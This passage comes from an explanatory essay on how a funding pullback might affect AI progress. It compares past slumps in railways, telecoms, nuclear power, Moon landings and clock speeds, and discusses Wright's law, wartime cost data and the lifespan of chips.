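Manufacturers instead put two or more processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores at the old speed use about twice the power and can do up to twice the work, if programmers can divide it between them. Graphics chips had far more cores, with hundreds and later thousands of small ones. The calculations in a neural network are easy to divide, so AI benefited greatly from the change.

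Chipmakers kept investing throughout the stall in clock speeds, so a lack of money didn't cause it. The stall is still relevant to a funding pullback because it shows how a plateau on one measure can hide progress on another. Most of the progress in computers that made current AI possible did not show up in clock speed.

| Case | Share prices recovered | Investment recovered | Technology meanwhile | What ended the slump |
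|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways after the 1840s | No clear date; dividends still only about matched bond yields in 1858 | About 15 to 19 years, in a new mania | Network grew 2.6-fold from 1847 to 1860 | Local demand for lines and new ways to borrow |
| US telecoms after 2000 | 15 years for the Nasdaq, over 25 for Cisco | Not within two decades | Traffic kept growing quickly | Broadband and video used up much of the spare fibre |
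| US nuclear construction after 1973 | No comparable share index | Not after 50 years | Output nearly tripled by 2000, but almost no new orders | Has not ended; China continued building |
| Crewed Moon landings after 1972 | Government programme | Not after 50 years | No landings, but better satellites and probes | Partial revival with cheaper rockets |
| Processor clock speeds after about 2005 | Not a financial bust | Investment never fell | Speed rose 1.6-fold in 20 years; total computing power rose far more | More cores and graphics chips |

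### Wright's law

Lower investment can also slow a technology by slowing production. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. In its general form, Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)

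A and b are constants for a given product. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

Suppose manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a machine, including 500 in the past year, and a unit now costs $100. The table compares doubling output every year with continuing to make 500 a year.

| Total made | Cost per unit | Time needed if output doubles yearly | Time needed if output stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
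| 1,000 | $100 | – | – |
| 2,000 | $80 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4,000 | $64 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 8,000 | $51 | 3 years | 14 years |

When output is flat, each 20% cut in cost takes twice as long as the one before. If production stopped, the cost would stay where it was.

An alternative is that costs fall with time, regardless of how much is produced. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calls this a generalisation of Moore's law, under which the cost of a transistor falls by a steady percentage each year. This law and the one based on cumulative production make different predictions about a pullback, but in ordinary years it is very hard to tell them apart. If production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, and both laws predict the same steady fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological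 progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasting errors were highly correlated.

Lower costs can also cause higher production. If a product gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to production experience, more people buy it, so production rises as the cost falls even if the manufacturer has learned nothing.

### American production in the Second World War

War production avoids much of this problem, because armies ordered tanks and aircraft to win battles, not because prices had dropped. Production also rose very quickly and then levelled off or fell, so cumulative production did not grow at a steady rate over time. Ford, for example, began building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month by September and made far fewer by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling after the peak.

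Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used three sets of wartime records to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Their basic equation was:

monthly change in cost = α + β × monthly growth in cumulative production

Both are log changes, which are close to percentage changes when small. α is how quickly costs fall regardless of production, and β is the effect of experience.

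The first set covers the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles. Labour per unit fell by 6.6% a month. Cumulative production grew by about 20.1% a month and β was −0.217, so experience accounted for about 0.217 × 20.1 = 4.4 percentage points of that fall. Time accounted for the other 2.2 points.

| Records | Share of the fall due to time | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series | 33% | 67% |
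| Unit costs of over 500 military products | 60% | 40% |
| Prices in army contracts | 54% | 46% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that time and experience contributed about equally to falling costs. If so, costs would keep falling when production stopped growing, but more slowly.

The result is an average over very different products. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappeared when each category was given its own time trend. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when the factory cut production. That pattern would make a pullback more damaging, but Lafond and colleagues did not find it across their data.

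The time trend covers everything that happened during the war apart from experience with a particular product, including government-funded research. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so they could not separate its effect. A pullback that cut chipmakers' research could therefore slow this part of the improvement too.

In a Freeze, a lab relies on chips' performance per dollar improving by about 30% a year. As a rough estimate, if half of that improvement came from growing experience, and experience stopped growing, the rate would fall to about 14%. The lab would need more than 17 years, instead of almost nine, to increase its compute tenfold. The actual rate would probably be between 14% and 30% for several years, because even flat production adds to experience. But wartime production mostly repeated fixed designs, while chipmakers replace theirs every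 year or two, so the half-and-half split may not apply to chips.

### Are data centres like railways?

Optimists about a crash often cite Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London who studies technological revolutions from the 18th century onward. In her account, a new technology first attracts a speculative bubble, which pays for networks that later generations use. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* applies this to AI and predicts that the bubble will burst but leave real benefits. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) likewise describes data centres as infrastructure. Perez told the newspaper that she had never seen a golden age without a crash.

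However, Perez classes data centres as production capacity, not as infrastructure like railways. She told Transformer that infrastructure matters because it gives businesses access to many more customers, as canals, railways and the telegraph did, and that a bubble is useful because such a network must be complete before it becomes profitable. AI companies sell through an internet that already exists, so she compares their data centres to "very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants".

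Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, expects AI data centres to be worth something to someone in the long run, whether or not the original investors profit.

Perez's distinction is useful but not enough to determine how much value would survive. A hydroelectric plant can produce cheap power for many decades after its first owner goes bankrupt, so production capacity can be a lasting benefit too. Having a complete network also matters less for AI, because half as many data centres can still do about half the work.

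The short life of chips is a better reason to doubt the comparison. Railway land stays useful for a century or more, and fibre ducts last for decades and let owners replace the cable cheaply. If owners retire 15% of their remaining AI chips each year, only 38% are left after six years and 9% after fifteen. British railway investment took about fifteen years to revive. If AI investment took as long, almost all the chips from the boom would be gone before another boom began.

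In the meantime, people would still find cheap uses for idle chips. A data centre's building, power connection and cooling system last much longer than its chips and could serve later generations of hardware, which would save a future investor time and money. Trained models and published methods don't wear out. After a crash in AI, though, the owners of what remained would have to buy most of the expensive equipment again.

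### How long a recovery could take

The economist Paul Krugman argues that if AI is a bubble and it bursts, a recession will almost certainly follow, and that recovery will be "painfully slow" even if the recession is short. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years. Similarly, the American recession of 2001, after the dot-com crash, lasted eight months, but employment took about four years to return to its previous level.

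Krugman's argument is about the economy, not AI capability, but a weak economy could prolong a pullback by reducing sales of AI services and advertising.

Britain's experience after 1847 was different. GDP fell by 12% by 1850, but wholesale prices fell by 24%, so the amount people produced may not have fallen. A long boom began around 1850, while railway investment was still collapsing. Odlyzko told Transformer that the railway crash did little harm to the wider economy because shareholders bore the losses and the major banks escaped. The AI boom relies much more on debt. O'Mara sees a closer match to the AI boom in the American railroad boom that ended in the panic of 1873 and a worldwide depression.

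How long the effects last depends on whether one measures share prices, investment or the technology itself. Share prices took at least 15 years to regain their peak after 2000. Railway investment took six years to recover after the 1830s mania and about 15 to 19 years after the 1840s mania. Investment in telecoms, nuclear construction and Moon landings had not recovered after several decades. Railway and telecoms technology did not stall, but reactor construction and Moon landings stopped for decades.

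The growth of railway and internet traffic is a better guide to how many people will use existing AI models than to how capable the best models will be. More passengers could use tracks that investors had already paid for, but a larger training run needs new spending. The investment figures are more relevant to frontier capability, though they probably overstate the delay. Telecom networks improved for two decades on reduced budgets because equipment became cheaper, and a lab could likewise pass its old level of compute before its spending recovered.

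The longest stalls had causes that may not apply to AI. The United States stopped landing people on the Moon because the program's only customer, the government, lost interest, and American utilities stopped ordering reactors partly because each one seemed to cost more than the last. AI has many customers, and the price of a given capability has been falling quickly. Railways and telecoms would be the better comparison if demand survived a pullback, but reactors would be closer if the next generation of models cost ten times as much and buyers saw little benefit.

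Five main cases are too few to estimate how likely each outcome is. They are also well known because something dramatic happened, which makes long slumps look more common than they are. Few people remember the railway mania of the 1830s, which was followed by a quick recovery, or the many industries in which investment dipped for a year or two and then resumed.

AI also has different costs from any of these industries. A railway company could stop building and still run trains on its existing track for decades, while an AI company that stops buying chips loses much of its capacity within a few years. But a company can copy a finished model to new chips at almost no cost, whereas making another Saturn V requires building the whole rocket again.
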